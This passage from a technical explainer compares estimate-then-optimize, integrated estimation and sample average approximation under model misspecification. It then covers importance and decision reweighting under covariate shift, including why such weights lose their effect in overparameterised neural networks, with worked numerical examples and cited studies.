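The same paper tests the ordering on simulated data. Its main inventory experiment is a *newsvendor* problem, in which a seller must choose stock levels before knowing demand. Five products have independent normal demands with means 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15 and a standard deviation of 1. Each missing unit costs 5 and each spare unit costs 1. The model assumes that product j has mean demand jθ, where θ is the only unknown parameter. The well-specified version uses the correct standard deviation, while the misspecified version assumes standard deviations of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 for the five products.

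With 10 to 50 observations and 50 random repetitions, ETO had the lowest regret and SAA the highest in the well-specified version, and the order reversed in the misspecified one. The same pattern appeared when the total order was capped at 40 units, and when demand depended on two features but the model assumed a uniform distribution instead of a normal one. A separate well-specified test with two products and 500 simulations compared the whole distribution of regret. ETO had the smallest average regret, average squared regret and average cubed regret, even in small samples.

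We can calculate from this design the total cost each method settles at when the model is misspecified. The lowest possible total cost for the five products is about 7.5. ETO overestimates the spread of four products, orders far too much of them and ends at about 15.1. IEO can lower θ to reduce the excess orders, but it still ends at about 14.3 because θ also sets the order for the fifth product, which then runs short. SAA reaches the minimum because it chooses each order separately. Training on decision cost removes only about a tenth of the regret here, and removing the rest requires a different model class.

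The portfolio experiment divides money between two assets, trading off average return against variance, with 10 to 50 observations and 100 repetitions. The assets have average returns of 12 and 15 and standard deviations of 3 and 6. The misspecified model swaps the two standard deviations and estimates only the averages. The three procedures ranked in the same order as before. With unlimited data, ETO would put about 15 per cent of the money in the steadier asset, whereas the best share is about 75 per cent. IEO can reach the best split, but only by estimating average returns of about 21 and −13. These estimates are useless as forecasts, and reusing them for another decision may give poor results.

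In another newsvendor experiment, the researchers moved the assumed standard deviations in steps from the wrong values to the right ones, and the ranking changed gradually. When the model was nearly right, ETO did best and all three regrets fell as data grew. When the model was more wrong, the order reversed, and the regrets of ETO and IEO stopped falling. Like the earlier simulations, this experiment doesn't show how often real models are wrong enough to reverse the ranking.

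### When the model is only slightly wrong

Elmachtoub and colleagues point out a gap in the unlimited-data theorems. In those theorems, even a slight error in the model can change which procedure is preferred. With a finite data set, a tiny bias can be much smaller than the noise.

Lan, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Data-Driven Optimization*, study this middle ground by letting the misspecification shrink as the data set grows. The true distribution lies at a distance of about n^(−α) from a member of the family. Nobody supposes that the world changes with the sample size. The device keeps the misspecification comparable to the estimation error, which is about n^(−1/2), and it gives three regimes:

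- *Mild* misspecification (α above 1/2) disappears faster than the noise. Only variance matters, so ETO does best, then IEO, then SAA.
- *Severe* misspecification (α between 0 and 1/2) disappears more slowly than the noise. Only bias matters, so the order is reversed.
- *Balanced* misspecification (α equal to 1/2) leaves both. SAA has the least bias and the most variance, ETO has the most bias and the least variance, and IEO is in between on both. Any of the three can have the lowest regret.

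In the balanced case, the expected regret multiplied by n approaches a variance term plus a bias term. The warehouse shows what this means for a fixed model. Suppose demand is nearly normal with a standard deviation of 30, and the remaining error in the shape shifts the order of ETO by B units from the best one. ETO has a lower expected squared error than SAA if

B² + 2,118/n < 4,019/n,

which means B must be below about 44/√n. That is 4.4 units with 100 days of data, 1.4 with 1,000 and 0.4 with 10,000. The same model can be good enough for a small data set and too wrong for a large one. The two-valued demand, with a shift of 41 units, is far above the limit in all three cases.

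Lan and colleagues tested the three regimes on a newsvendor problem, with α set to 2 (mild), 0.5 (balanced) and 0.1 (severe). With 100 observations, these values correspond to departures of 0.0001, 0.1 and 0.63. The predicted rankings held in the mild and severe cases for both directions of misspecification they tried. IEO had the lowest regret in the balanced case, though the theory doesn't guarantee that.

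The direction of the error matters as well as its size. In the formula, the bias of ETO depends on how differently ETO and SAA respond to the way the truth departs from the model. If both decisions shift by the same amount, the bias is zero to first order. This always happens when the departure is equivalent, to first order, to a change in the model's parameters, because maximum likelihood then adjusts the parameters to match it.

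In their example, the model is a family of normal distributions with variance 1 and unknown mean, while the true density is proportional to (1 + tz) times the standard normal density, or zero where 1 + tz is negative. The true density is not normal for any positive t, but for small t it is almost the same as a normal density with mean t. With t = 0.1, the fitted model's 95 per cent point is 1.745 and the true one is 1.737. Given a large enough sample, a goodness-of-fit test could reject this model, but using the true density instead would barely change the decision.

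Elmachtoub and colleagues analyse finite samples directly. Their results favour IEO when the misspecification is substantial. If it is slight, ETO can still be less likely than IEO to produce very large regrets, even though its regret settles at a higher level as the sample grows.

### Linear problems

The results above are for costs that curve smoothly around the best decision, where regret falls as 1/n whether estimation and optimisation are separate or integrated, and only the constants differ. Hu, Kallus and Mao (2022) studied linear problems, such as choosing a route, in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* reports their finding that regret can fall at a much faster rate with plain regression followed by optimisation than with the integrated approach, provided the model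 family is well specified.

A rough calculation shows why the regret from plain regression can fall so fast. If prediction errors are about e, they can change the decision only where the best two options differ by less than about e, and the loss there is at most about e. If the share of such near-ties is also proportional to e, the regret is proportional to e², and so to 1/n when e shrinks as 1/√n. The result depends on assumptions like this one about the noise. It doesn't carry over to a misspecified class, because the errors there stop shrinking.

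So whether a problem is linear or nonlinear, that alone is no reason to abandon plain regression or likelihood fitting before checking whether the model class is adequate.

### A test for harmful misspecification

The theorems suggest a test with three comparisons, all on held-out data.

1. Fit the same model class twice on the same training data, once by likelihood (ETO) and once on decision cost (IEO). Compare the average cost of the resulting decisions on the held-out cases. As the previous section explained, the difference in cost equals the difference in regret.
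2. Repeat this with an eighth, a quarter, a half and all of the training data, keeping the held-out cases the same. Average over several random subsets at each smaller size.
3. Fit a richer class by likelihood and repeat both steps. The new class should add something that could change decisions, such as a second peak in demand, a missing input or a bend in the cost function.

| Pattern in held-out cost | What it suggests | What can imitate it |
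|---|---|---|
| ETO does at least as well as IEO at every size, and a richer class brings no gain | Misspecification does little harm | Too few costly cases in the data, or IEO training that stopped at a poor solution |
| IEO does better, and its lead persists or grows with more data | Another member of the same class makes better decisions | A few expensive held-out cases |
| ETO does better with little data and IEO with more | The model is slightly wrong, and its bias now exceeds the noise | Chance differences between the training subsets |
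| ETO and IEO level off together, and a richer class does better | No member of the class makes good enough decisions | Trying many richer classes and reporting the best |

If the second or third pattern holds up, reweighting or training on decision cost may help. If ETO and IEO level off together and a richer class does better, changing the class is the better choice. Both problems can occur at once, as in the five-product experiment, where IEO slightly outperforms ETO and a better class would far outperform both.

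If the two fits level off together and the richer class doesn't help either, the remaining loss may be unavoidable given the available inputs. The richer class may also lack a needed feature, or have too many parameters for the amount of data. *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* cautions that, in a finite sample, a small misspecified model can beat a correct one with many parameters. Repeating the third step with more data helps separate these explanations, because more data reduces the noise from extra parameters but doesn't supply a missing feature.

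For the warehouse, the third step could be to replace the normal family with two-point distributions. This class includes the true distribution, and ETO then chooses the same orders as SAA. With 50 days of data, its expected regret drops from 42 to 11, which would show that the normal shape was the problem.

Rare, expensive cases make the first comparison noisy. Ordering 159 costs about 41 less than ordering 200 on an ordinary day, but about 772 more on a busy day. The average difference is 41 in favour of ordering 200, with a day-to-day standard deviation of 244. It takes about 144 held-out days for the average difference to reach twice its standard error. With 30 held-out days, the worse order has an 18 per cent chance of looking cheaper. The evaluator should compute the difference for each case, report the standard error of the average, and count how many cases produce most of the average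 difference. If only two or three do, the comparison is not yet informative.

Training noise affects the second comparison. According to Elmachtoub and colleagues, IEO's regret approaches its final level at the rate 1/n, while ETO's generally varies around its own final level by an amount proportional to 1/√n. The difference arises because IEO converges to the parameters with the lowest expected cost in the class, where small errors barely change the cost. ETO usually converges to parameters where the expected cost still has a slope, so a small error can raise or lower it. In the warehouse with 50 days of data, ETO's regret averages 42 with a standard deviation of 14. A single learning curve may therefore seem to improve or flatten out by chance.

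Averaging removes much of this variation, so the averages can show what level the curve is approaching. Fitting a constant plus a multiple of 1/n to the average regrets of ETO at 30 and 50 days gives a final level of about 40, close to the true value of 41. With real data, the evaluator would fit the curve to cost instead of regret and would need more than two points. Random subsets of one data set overlap, so the spread between them understates the uncertainty. If all the subsets lack busy days, every curve will level off in the wrong place.

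## Reweighting the training examples, and the conditions under which it works

If the tests in the previous section show that another member of the same model class would lead to better decisions, reweighting is often the cheapest way to reach it. The developer keeps the model and the loss, and changes only how much each training example counts. Weighted least squares picks the function f that minimises

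(1/n) Σ v(xᵢ) × (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²,

where v(xᵢ) is the weight on example i.

### Weights for a change in the inputs

Much of the theory concerns cases where the inputs in the training data differ in frequency from the inputs in use. The standard correction multiplies the loss on each training example by an *importance weight*, w(x) = p_use(x) / p_train(x), where p_use(x) is how common the input x is in use and p_train(x) is how common it is in the training data. An input that makes up 2 per cent of the training data and 10 per cent of the cases in use gets a weight of 5. Because p_train(x) × w(x) = p_use(x), the weighted average loss on the training data is an unbiased estimate of the average loss in use.

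The correction assumes *covariate shift*, meaning that the inputs become more or less common but the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. If the depot's workload at x = 1 drops from 11 to 9 after the training data end, no weighting of the old records can reveal the change.

Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, worked out when importance weights matter for models fitted by maximum likelihood. Gogolashvili, Zecchin and colleagues (2023), in *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?*, summarise the result. If the model is misspecified, the unweighted fit approaches the member of the class closest to the truth over the training inputs. With importance weights, the fit approaches the member closest to the truth over the inputs in use, which can be very different.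 If the class contains the truth, as with the depot's table of six entries, the weights are unnecessary.

Gogolashvili and colleagues extended this to *kernel ridge regression*, which minimises squared error plus a penalty that discourages complicated functions. The model class depends on the kernel, a function that measures how similar two inputs are. Some kernels give straight lines and others give flexible curves, so the analysis covers both small and large classes. They proved that the fit approaches the best fit under whatever weights the developer uses. Their error bound has two parts. The first comes from limited data and shrinks as the data grow. The second is the distance between the best fit under the chosen weights and the best fit under the correct importance weights. More data don't reduce that distance, which is zero if the class contains the truth or can approximate it arbitrarily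 closely.

Their simulations used training inputs centred on 0 and test inputs centred on 1.5. A flexible Gaussian kernel did slightly better without weights when the true function was smooth, but weighting helped when the function was almost a step. A Gaussian kernel can approximate even a step if it has enough data, so weighting presumably helped because the data were limited and complicated functions were penalised. A model class that is rich enough in theory can therefore behave like a misspecified one in practice. With a kernel that allowed only straight lines, the unweighted line fitted the training data but predicted the test data badly, and weighting clearly helped.

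*Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives finite-sample results for models with a fixed number of parameters. If the model class contains the truth, unweighted maximum likelihood is *minimax optimal*, meaning that no other method has a smaller worst-case error, up to a constant factor. This holds even if some inputs are vastly more common in use than in training. The paper also shows that in some misspecified cases the weighted fit converges to the best fit for the inputs met in use, but the unweighted fit does not.

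The results supporting weighting are narrower than those supporting leaving the data unweighted. The error bound for weighted likelihood requires an upper limit on the weights. Weighted likelihood is proven minimax optimal only for input distributions and model classes chosen for the proof. Misspecification is necessary for weighting to improve the best fit, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular weighted fit will be better.

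### The weight for a decision

Importance weights correct for how often an input occurs, and decision weights for how much an error there costs. To minimise the average regret in use, a developer needs both. If s(x) is the decision weight and e(x) the prediction error, the goal is a small average of s(x) × e(x)² over the inputs in use. Converting this to an average over the training data multiplies each term by w(x), so the full weight is

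v(x) = w(x) × s(x).

In the investment example, an error was 100 times as costly where k = 1 as where k = 100. Suppose the inputs with k = 1 make up 10 per cent of the training data but half of the cases in use. Their importance weight is 5 and the weight for the rest is 0.56, a ratio of 9. Multiplying by the decision weights raises the ratio to 900. Both sets of weights are needed because importance weights don't account for the higher cost of errors where k = 1, and decision weights don't account for those inputs being more common in use than in the training data.

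The decision weight applies only to squared error or another measure of prediction error. When an evaluator computes the loss from the decisions, that loss already includes the sensitivity, so only the importance weight applies. If the model's decisions affect which inputs it receives, as happens in planning, the importance weights change with the model.

### When weighted squared error equals regret

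In the investment example, weighting the squared error by 1/k makes it exactly proportional to the regret, provided that k is known from the input. Noise in the outcomes doesn't spoil this. Let m(x) be the true average outcome at x. The expected weighted squared error there is

s(x) × (f(x) − m(x))² + s(x) × (variance of the noise at x).

The second term is the same for every model, so with unlimited data the weighted fit has the lowest regret in its class.

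The weight must depend on the input, not on the outcome. Suppose, as in an earlier example, the depot's workload at x = 1 is 9 on two days out of three and 15 on the third, with an average of 11. If the developer gives the busy days four times the weight because they seem more important, the best prediction becomes (2 × 9 + 4 × 15) / 6 = 13, which is no longer the average. Similarly, a weather model trained with extra weight on record-breaking days would make forecasts that were too extreme on days that looked the same but turned out mild.

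For other smooth costs, the match holds only for small errors, and the sensitivity may be unknown. With the cost e^a − a y, the sensitivity is one divided by the average outcome, which is what the model is supposed to predict. A developer can fit an unweighted model first and calculate the sensitivities from its predictions. But if this pilot model predicts 20 where the true average is 10, the weight there is half what it should be.

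Threshold decisions are harder because no fixed weight on squared error reproduces their loss. Which errors matter depends on the true value, which is unknown. One workaround is to give more weight to inputs where a pilot model predicts values close to the threshold. At the depot, the developer can do this without knowing in advance that x = 1 is the problem. Weighting each situation by one over the squared distance between the six-point line's prediction and the threshold of 10 gives the line 7.9 + 2.95x, which predicts 10.8 at x = 1 and leads to no wrong calls.

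The same method doesn't help when the workloads are 12, 8, 8, 8, 8, 12. The unweighted line is flat at 9.3, so its predictions are all equally far from the threshold and every situation gets the same weight. Refitting therefore returns the same line, which gives two wrong decisions, even though another line gives only one.

In threshold decisions, a very accurate model can't make many avoidable mistakes. Gogolashvili and colleagues consider outcomes of +1 or −1 and a rule that follows the sign of the prediction. The rate of avoidable mistakes is at most the root-mean-square distance between the prediction and the true average, and the bound is tighter when few inputs have true averages near zero. But the bound can't be used to rank two inaccurate models, as the depot's first two lines showed, and their convergence result for these decisions assumes that the model class contains the true average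 function.

### Conditions on the model

Reweighting helps only if the model class is misspecified, or effectively so given the available data. Otherwise, it only adds variance. Suppose we fit a line through the origin to data with one input, and the true relationship is such a line with noise of constant size. The training inputs are normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and the inputs in use are normal with mean 1 and the same variance. By the standard large-sample formulas, the importance-weighted fit has about 3.4 times as much expected excess error as the unweighted fit. If the mean in use is 2, it has about 37 times as much. Both fits approach the true line as the training set grows, but the weighted fit needs much more data to get equally close.

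The class must also contain a function that is good enough wherever the decision is sensitive. The depot with high workloads at both ends fails this condition, because no line gets every decision right. The developer can check the condition by fitting the class with zero weight on every example outside the sensitive region. With enough data, no other weights can give a lower squared error in that region, provided that the evaluation weights inputs there the same way as the fit. If the decisions there are still poor, the problem is probably the class. But if the region contains few examples, the fit may also be noisy, so a comparison with a richer class is useful here too.

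Finally, the forecast has to target the right quantity. The shop in the earlier example needs a quantile of demand, and no weights on squared error will produce one, so the shop has to switch to a loss that targets the quantile. If its model is misspecified, it can then weight that loss, because the argument for importance weights applies to any loss.

### Conditions on the data

The training data must cover the sensitive region. Suppose two depots have records only for x = 2 to x = 5, with identical workloads. At x = 1, the first depot has a workload of 11 and the second has 9. Any weighted fit gives both depots the same line, and so the same decision at x = 1, which is wrong for one of them. The importance weight at x = 1 would have to be infinite, and the records contain no example there to apply it to.

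The developer must also be able to estimate the weights. Decision weights come from the costs, but importance weights usually require a sample of inputs, though not outcomes, from the conditions of use. Estimating the input densities in training and in use separately, then dividing one by the other, can work badly because the division magnifies the errors (Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi, 2024, *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation*). Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, describe several methods that estimate the ratio directly. Another option is to train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from inputs in use. If the two sets are the same size and the classifier gives an input an 80 per cent chance of coming from use, its weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

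Small errors in the weights can lead to wrong decisions. Suppose x = 5 appears as often as each of the other situations in the depot's records, but only one-twentieth as often when the model is used. With the correct weight of 0.05, the line predicts 10.04 at x = 1 and every decision is right. With an estimated weight of 0.07, it predicts 9.98 and the depot is one crew short.

Estimating the weights also slows learning, because errors in the weights carry over into the fitted model. Kato and colleagues cite a result for a kernel-based method in which the error in the weights shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, where n is the sample size. If the error shrinks as n to the power −1/3, for example, halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times at the 1/√n rate.

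Kato and colleagues propose a *doubly robust* method, which adds a second, flexible model of the outcome. This model predicts outcomes for the inputs seen in use, and the method corrects its errors with the weighted training data. With enough data, the final model approaches the best fit for use if either the weights or the flexible model is accurate. But the developer could also use an accurate flexible model directly, so the method makes most sense when the final model has to be simple, perhaps because it must run quickly or be easy to inspect.

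### Effective sample size

Weighting makes the fit depend more on some examples and therefore less on the rest. The *effective sample size* measures how much information is left:

n_eff = (Σ vᵢ)² / Σ vᵢ².

The formula comes from the variance of a weighted average. If each outcome has noise of variance σ², the weighted average has variance σ² × Σ vᵢ² / (Σ vᵢ)², the same as a plain average of n_eff examples. For more complicated models, the formula is only a guide.

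Suppose 100 of 10,000 examples have a weight of 100, and the other 9,900 have a weight of 1. The weights add up to 19,900 and their squares to 1,009,900, so the effective sample size is n_eff = 19,900² / 1,009,900, or about 392. The variance of the weighted average is about 25 times that of a plain average of all 10,000. The 100 rare examples make up 1 per cent of the data but carry about half the total weight. Increasing their weight further would lower the effective sample size towards 100, because weighting can't add information about the region those examples come from.

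Misspecification adds another source of variance. The large-sample variance formula in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (Zhang, Xie and Zhang, 2026) has one term for noise in the outcomes and another for the model's misfit. The misfit term remains even if the outcomes have no noise, because the fit still depends on which inputs are in the sample. The effective sample size can therefore make a weighted fit look more reliable than it is.

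Some of the loss in effective sample size is avoidable. Suppose one type of sensor recorded 90 per cent of the training data but will record only 10 per cent of the cases in use, and sensor type is unrelated to the outcome. Importance weights that include sensor type are 1/9 for examples from that type and 9 for the rest, which cuts the effective sample size to 12 per cent of the data. If nothing else changed between training and use, no reweighting was needed.

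In *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift*, Jiao, Kang and colleagues (2026) address this by first learning a smaller set of features that predict the outcome, then estimating the weights from those features alone. Their method had the highest average accuracy of four variants across six data sets. But if the first step discards an input that affects the outcome, the relationship between features and outcomes may differ between training and use, in which case weighting no longer corrects the shift.

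### Clipping and flattening the weights

Developers can accept some bias to reduce variance. *Clipping* replaces every weight above a cap with the cap. *Flattening*, which Kimura and Hino credit to Shimodaira, raises each weight to a power λ between 0 and 1, where λ = 0 gives no weighting and λ = 1 gives full weighting. Kimura and Hino also describe *relative weights*, which divide p_use by a mixture of p_use and p_train. If p_use makes up a share λ of the mixture, no weight can exceed 1/λ.

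A model that can predict only one number for all inputs, fitted to the same 10,000 examples, shows how much correction is best. The 100 rare examples have a different average outcome from the common ones, and the correct weights, which apply the full correction, are 100 for each rare example and 1 for each common one. Lower weights on the rare examples make the prediction less noisy but pull it towards the common average. The last column shows when each of the four weights gives the smallest expected squared distance between the prediction and the correct best fit.

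| Weight on each rare example | Share of total weight | Effective sample size | Best of the four when the noise is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (full) | 50% | 392 | below 4.5 times the gap in averages |
| 50 (cap of 50) | 34% | 854 | 4.5 to 12 times the gap |
| 10 (cap of 10, or λ = ½) | 9% | 5,970 | 12 to 33 times the gap |
| 1 (none) | 1% | 10,000 | more than 33 times the gap |

"Noise" means the standard deviation of single outcomes around their average. Full weighting removes a large bias, so it is best over a wide range of noise levels despite its small effective sample size. A low effective sample size is therefore a reason to check the noise, but not enough on its own to reject the weights.

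The cap on the importance weights should rise with the amount of data, because more data reduces the noise in the fit but not the bias from a fixed cap. Gogolashvili and colleagues prove that with a suitably rising cap, kernel ridge regression can learn almost as fast as it would without shift, even if the weights have no upper limit before capping.

Clipping and flattening have the same effect in the table, but they can differ a lot when some weights have to be small. At the depot, the sixth situation needs a weight below 1/16. A cap of 1 leaves its weight of 0.05 unchanged. Flattening with λ = ½ raises it to 0.22, which lowers the prediction at x = 1 to 9.6 and makes the decision wrong again. Clipping is safer when the harm comes from common but unimportant examples that dominate the fit.

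### Choosing how much to correct

The developer can choose the cap or the exponent by cross-validation, which repeatedly sets aside part of the data, fits the model to the rest and measures the loss on the part set aside. Under covariate shift, ordinary cross-validation estimates the loss on inputs distributed like the training data instead of the loss in use. *Importance-weighted cross-validation* corrects this by multiplying the loss on each held-out example by that example's importance weight. Kimura and Hino show that this gives an almost unbiased estimate of the loss in use. They also report experiments by Kouw and Loog in which estimates of this kind were consistently too low.

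The validation weights should stay at full strength even when the training weights are clipped or flattened. Otherwise the comparison favours models with too little correction. But full weights make the comparison noisy. If the 10,000 examples are split into five equal parts, each part has about 20 of the rare examples and an effective sample size of about 78, so differences between neighbouring exponents may be mostly due to chance.

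Because a single choice is so uncertain, Zhang, Xie and Zhang propose averaging over several degrees of correction. They fit a linear model at each of 11 exponents from 0 to 1, then choose how much each model contributes to the average. The fully weighted model serves as a reference because it is approximately unbiased for the model that fits best in use. But it is noisy, and the predictions of a model with a similar exponent can be close to its predictions partly because both models have fitted the same noise. Their criterion is therefore the squared difference between the averaged and reference predictions, summed over inputs from use, plus a penalty for the noise the two share.

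They prove that if the model is misspecified, the resulting average does about as well as the best possible average of the same candidates, given enough data. If the model is well specified, a penalty that grows with the sample size moves the average towards the unweighted fit. The proofs assume that the importance weights have an upper limit. In simulations with 50 to 200 training examples and a misspecified linear model, the unweighted fit did well when data were few and noisy, and stronger weighting did better as the noise fell.

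They also tested the method on US birth records, fitting a linear model to samples of births in 2016 and using it to predict birth weights in 2024. The table shows how much each method's mean squared error exceeded the lowest in the same repetition, averaged over 1,000 repetitions, in hundredths of a square kilogram.

| Method | 50 training examples | 200 training examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average over exponents | 1.03 | 0.051 |
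| One exponent, chosen by weighted cross-validation | 1.10 | 0.070 |
| No weights | 1.12 | 0.088 |
| Weights clipped at the 90th percentile | 1.42 | 0.097 |
| Full weights | 1.42 | 0.099 |

Averaging did best at both sizes, and full weighting did worse than no weighting. Averaging beat no weighting by less than 0.001 square kilograms, which is very small for babies who weigh around 3 kilograms. The test measured prediction error, not how good any decision was, so it supports averaging more as a way to limit the damage from bad weights than as a way to improve decisions.

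### A procedure and a stopping rule

Before reweighting, the developer should confirm that the model forecasts the right quantity and that the comparisons in the previous section point to harmful misspecification. Reweighting then requires training data, a sample of the inputs the model receives in use, and held-out cases with known outcomes.

1. Find the sensitive region from the decision weights or, for a threshold, from a pilot model's predictions near it. Count the training examples there. If there are none, collect some before going further.
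2. Fit the class to that region alone. If the decisions there remain poor and a richer class improves them, change the class instead of the weights.
3. Estimate the importance weights, leaving out inputs that clearly have no bearing on the outcome. Multiply them by the decision weights and calculate the effective sample size.
4. Fit the model without weights, with full weights and with a few caps or exponents in between. Large neural networks may respond very little to any of these, for reasons the next section explains.
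5. For each fit, calculate the cost of its decisions on the held-out cases, multiplied by the full importance weights. Compare it case by case with the unweighted fit and calculate the standard error of the average difference.
6. Among the weighted fits that beat the unweighted one by at least two standard errors, choose the one with the least correction whose cost is within one standard error of the lowest. Check it once on fresh data, because the best of several fits on the same cases tends to look better than it is.

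For a threshold decision, the developer can recalculate the weights from the chosen model and repeat steps 4 to 6, stopping at the first round that doesn't lower the held-out cost.

If no weighted fit passes the two-standard-error test, the developer should keep the unweighted model and stop adjusting the weights. If the standard errors are too large to rule out a worthwhile improvement, more examples from the sensitive region would help more than another set of weights. If the standard errors are small and decision cost is still too high, the remaining options are to use a richer model class or to train directly on decision cost.

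## Reweighting large neural networks

Reweighting changes a fitted model by reducing some errors and increasing others. A large neural network can often fit every training example exactly, which leaves no errors to trade off. Suppose the depot has no record for x = 1 and replaces its line with a quartic, a polynomial with five parameters. Exactly one quartic passes through the five recorded workloads, 8, 12, 13, 14 and 50. Its weighted squared error is zero for any positive weights, so all such weights give the same curve. The curve predicts 3.6 at x = 1, where the true workload is 11, so the depot is one crew short.

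Giving x = 5 a weight of one-thousandth doesn't change this. Deleting the record does, because the cubic through the other four points predicts 10.5 at x = 1, which leads to the right decision. Shrinking a weight towards zero gradually moved the straight line to the fit it would have had without that example, but a model that fits every point doesn't change until the weight is exactly zero.

### Why the weights drop out

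Because a large network usually has more parameters than training examples, many settings of the parameters fit the data perfectly, and the weighted loss is equally low for all of them. The training algorithm determines which one the network ends up with. Most networks learn by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly moves the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers the loss fastest.

Suppose a model predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ and has a single training example, with inputs (1, 2) and outcome 5. The settings (5, 0), (3, 1) and (1, 2) all fit it. With squared loss and a start at zero, every step points along (1, 2), so training ends at θ = (1, 2). Giving the example a weight of 10 makes the steps longer, but they still point along (1, 2), so that is still the only fit training can reach. With more examples, each step is a combination of their input vectors. If no input vector is a combination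 of the others, only one such combination fits all the outcomes, whatever the weights.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022) used this argument in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* to prove that weighted and plain training of such linear models lead to the same parameters if the training error goes to zero. The result also covers methods that keep changing the weights during training, for example by raising them on whichever group has the highest loss. They fitted a linear model with 784 parameters to six images of handwritten digits, and plain, weighted and group-based training all converged to the same point. They also proved that for neural networks the difference between weighted and plain training vanishes as the layers become infinitely wide. A penalty on large parameters changes this only if it is strong enough to make the model fit the training data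 noticeably worse.

Classifiers usually learn with logistic loss, which never quite reaches zero. Once an example is well on the right side of the boundary, its loss is roughly e^(−m), where the *margin* m is the model's score in favour of the correct class. Training can always lower this loss further by scaling up all the scores. A weight of w turns the loss into

w × e^(−m) = e^(−(m − log w)),

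so it has the same effect as subtracting a fixed amount, log w, from the margin. A weight of 256 is worth about 5.5 units. That matters while margins are small, but they grow without limit if the data are *separable*, meaning that the model can classify every training example correctly. The examples closest to the boundary then dominate the loss, and for a linear classifier the boundary approaches the *maximum-margin* position, as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. This happens whatever the weights, as long as they are positive.

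The fading can be extremely slow. Suppose we have two training examples, a negative one at x = −1 and a positive one at x = 1, and the score is bx + c. Without weights, the boundary stays at 0. The table shows where the boundary lies if the positive example has weight 256, the loss is exactly e^(−m), and training starts at b = c = 0 and takes very small steps. Training time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

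| Training time | Boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.70 |
| 100 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | −0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.16 |

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that this is the general pattern for linear classifiers on separable data. For any weights between two fixed positive limits, the classifier's distance from the maximum-margin solution shrinks in proportion to one over the logarithm of training time. If the data aren't separable, the weights permanently affect the boundary. For neural networks, Xu and colleagues proved the weaker result that, as a penalty on the parameters shrinks to zero, the margin approaches the same maximum whatever the weights. Their experiments used networks with five hidden units on two-dimensional synthetic data.

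### Experiments on trained networks

The main experimental evidence comes from *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2019). Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network, a standard type for images, to tell cats from dogs using 5,000 photographs of each. They tried 17 settings of the class weights, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, that number had no clear relationship to the weights.

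On average, 82 per cent of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Networks trained with the same weighting but different random seeds agreed 78 per cent of the time. Changing the weighting therefore seems to have altered the decisions no more than changing the seed. The comparison slightly favours this conclusion, because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine seeds before comparing the weightings, which removed some of the noise from the 82 per cent figure.

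They also saw the effect of the weights fade in the same way when they fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to recognise whether two sentences have the same meaning. But the results with the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, and people typically fine-tune BERT for three or four, so training may normally stop while the weights still have a large effect.

L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared size of the parameters, restored some of the weights' influence. It keeps the scores from growing without limit, so the fixed shift of log w never becomes negligible. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, doesn't limit the scores and didn't restore the weights' influence. A deeper residual network still responded to the weights after 1,000 passes, but only if it used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. Byrd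 and Lipton could not fully explain this result.

Under L2 regularisation, the effect of a weight depends on the strength of the penalty. In the two-example problem, if a penalty holds b at 5 and leaves c free, a weight of 256 puts the boundary at −0.55. If the penalty is weaker and b reaches 10, the same weight puts the boundary at −0.28. A developer who calculates a weight from the costs of errors therefore has no reason to expect it to have the intended effect, and has to tune the penalty and the weight together.

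When Byrd and Lipton discarded part of one class, the network assigned more test images to the other class, and weights meant to correct the imbalance didn't correct it. The same thing happened at the depot, where deleting the record for x = 5 changed the curve but reducing its weight didn't.

### Stopping early or retraining the last layer

In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) explain what the weights do before their effect fades. They trained a three-layer network on 220 images of handwritten digits, 100 from each of two classes and 10 from each of two others. Without weights, the network separated the training images of the two common classes from each other by step 40 and those of the common classes from the rare ones by step 150, but it began to separate the two rare classes from each other only at step 183. With weights inversely proportional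 to class frequency, it improved on common and rare classes at the same time, by step 70.

In a simplified linear model, the time needed to learn a distinction is inversely proportional to its strength in the data, which grows with the square root of the number of examples. If the common classes are ten times as large as the rare ones, the model learns to separate them about 3.2 times as fast. Weighting classes by the inverse square root of their frequency makes the two speeds equal. The final model is the same with or without weights. Weighting therefore helps the rare classes if training stops after the weighted model has learned them but before the unweighted one has. The theory doesn't give that stopping time for a real network.

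Another option is to retrain only the last layer on fresh examples and leave the rest of the network as it is. The last layer has far fewer parameters than the whole network, so it often can't fit all the retraining data, and then the weights keep their effect. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, worked out how large they should be. They assume two classes that form equally wide bell-shaped clusters, and a last layer fitted by squared loss. Let r be the ratio of common to rare examples, π the share of rare ones, and δ the number of input features of the last layer divided by the number of examples. The weight on the rare class that gives both classes the same error rate is

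r + (r − 1) × δ / (2π − δ).

With 800 common and 200 rare examples, r is 4 and π is 0.2. The usual rule would set the weight to 4. That is nearly right with 20 features, where the formula gives 4.2, but with 200 features the formula gives 7. No finite weight makes the two error rates equal once the number of features reaches twice the number of rare examples, which is 400 here.

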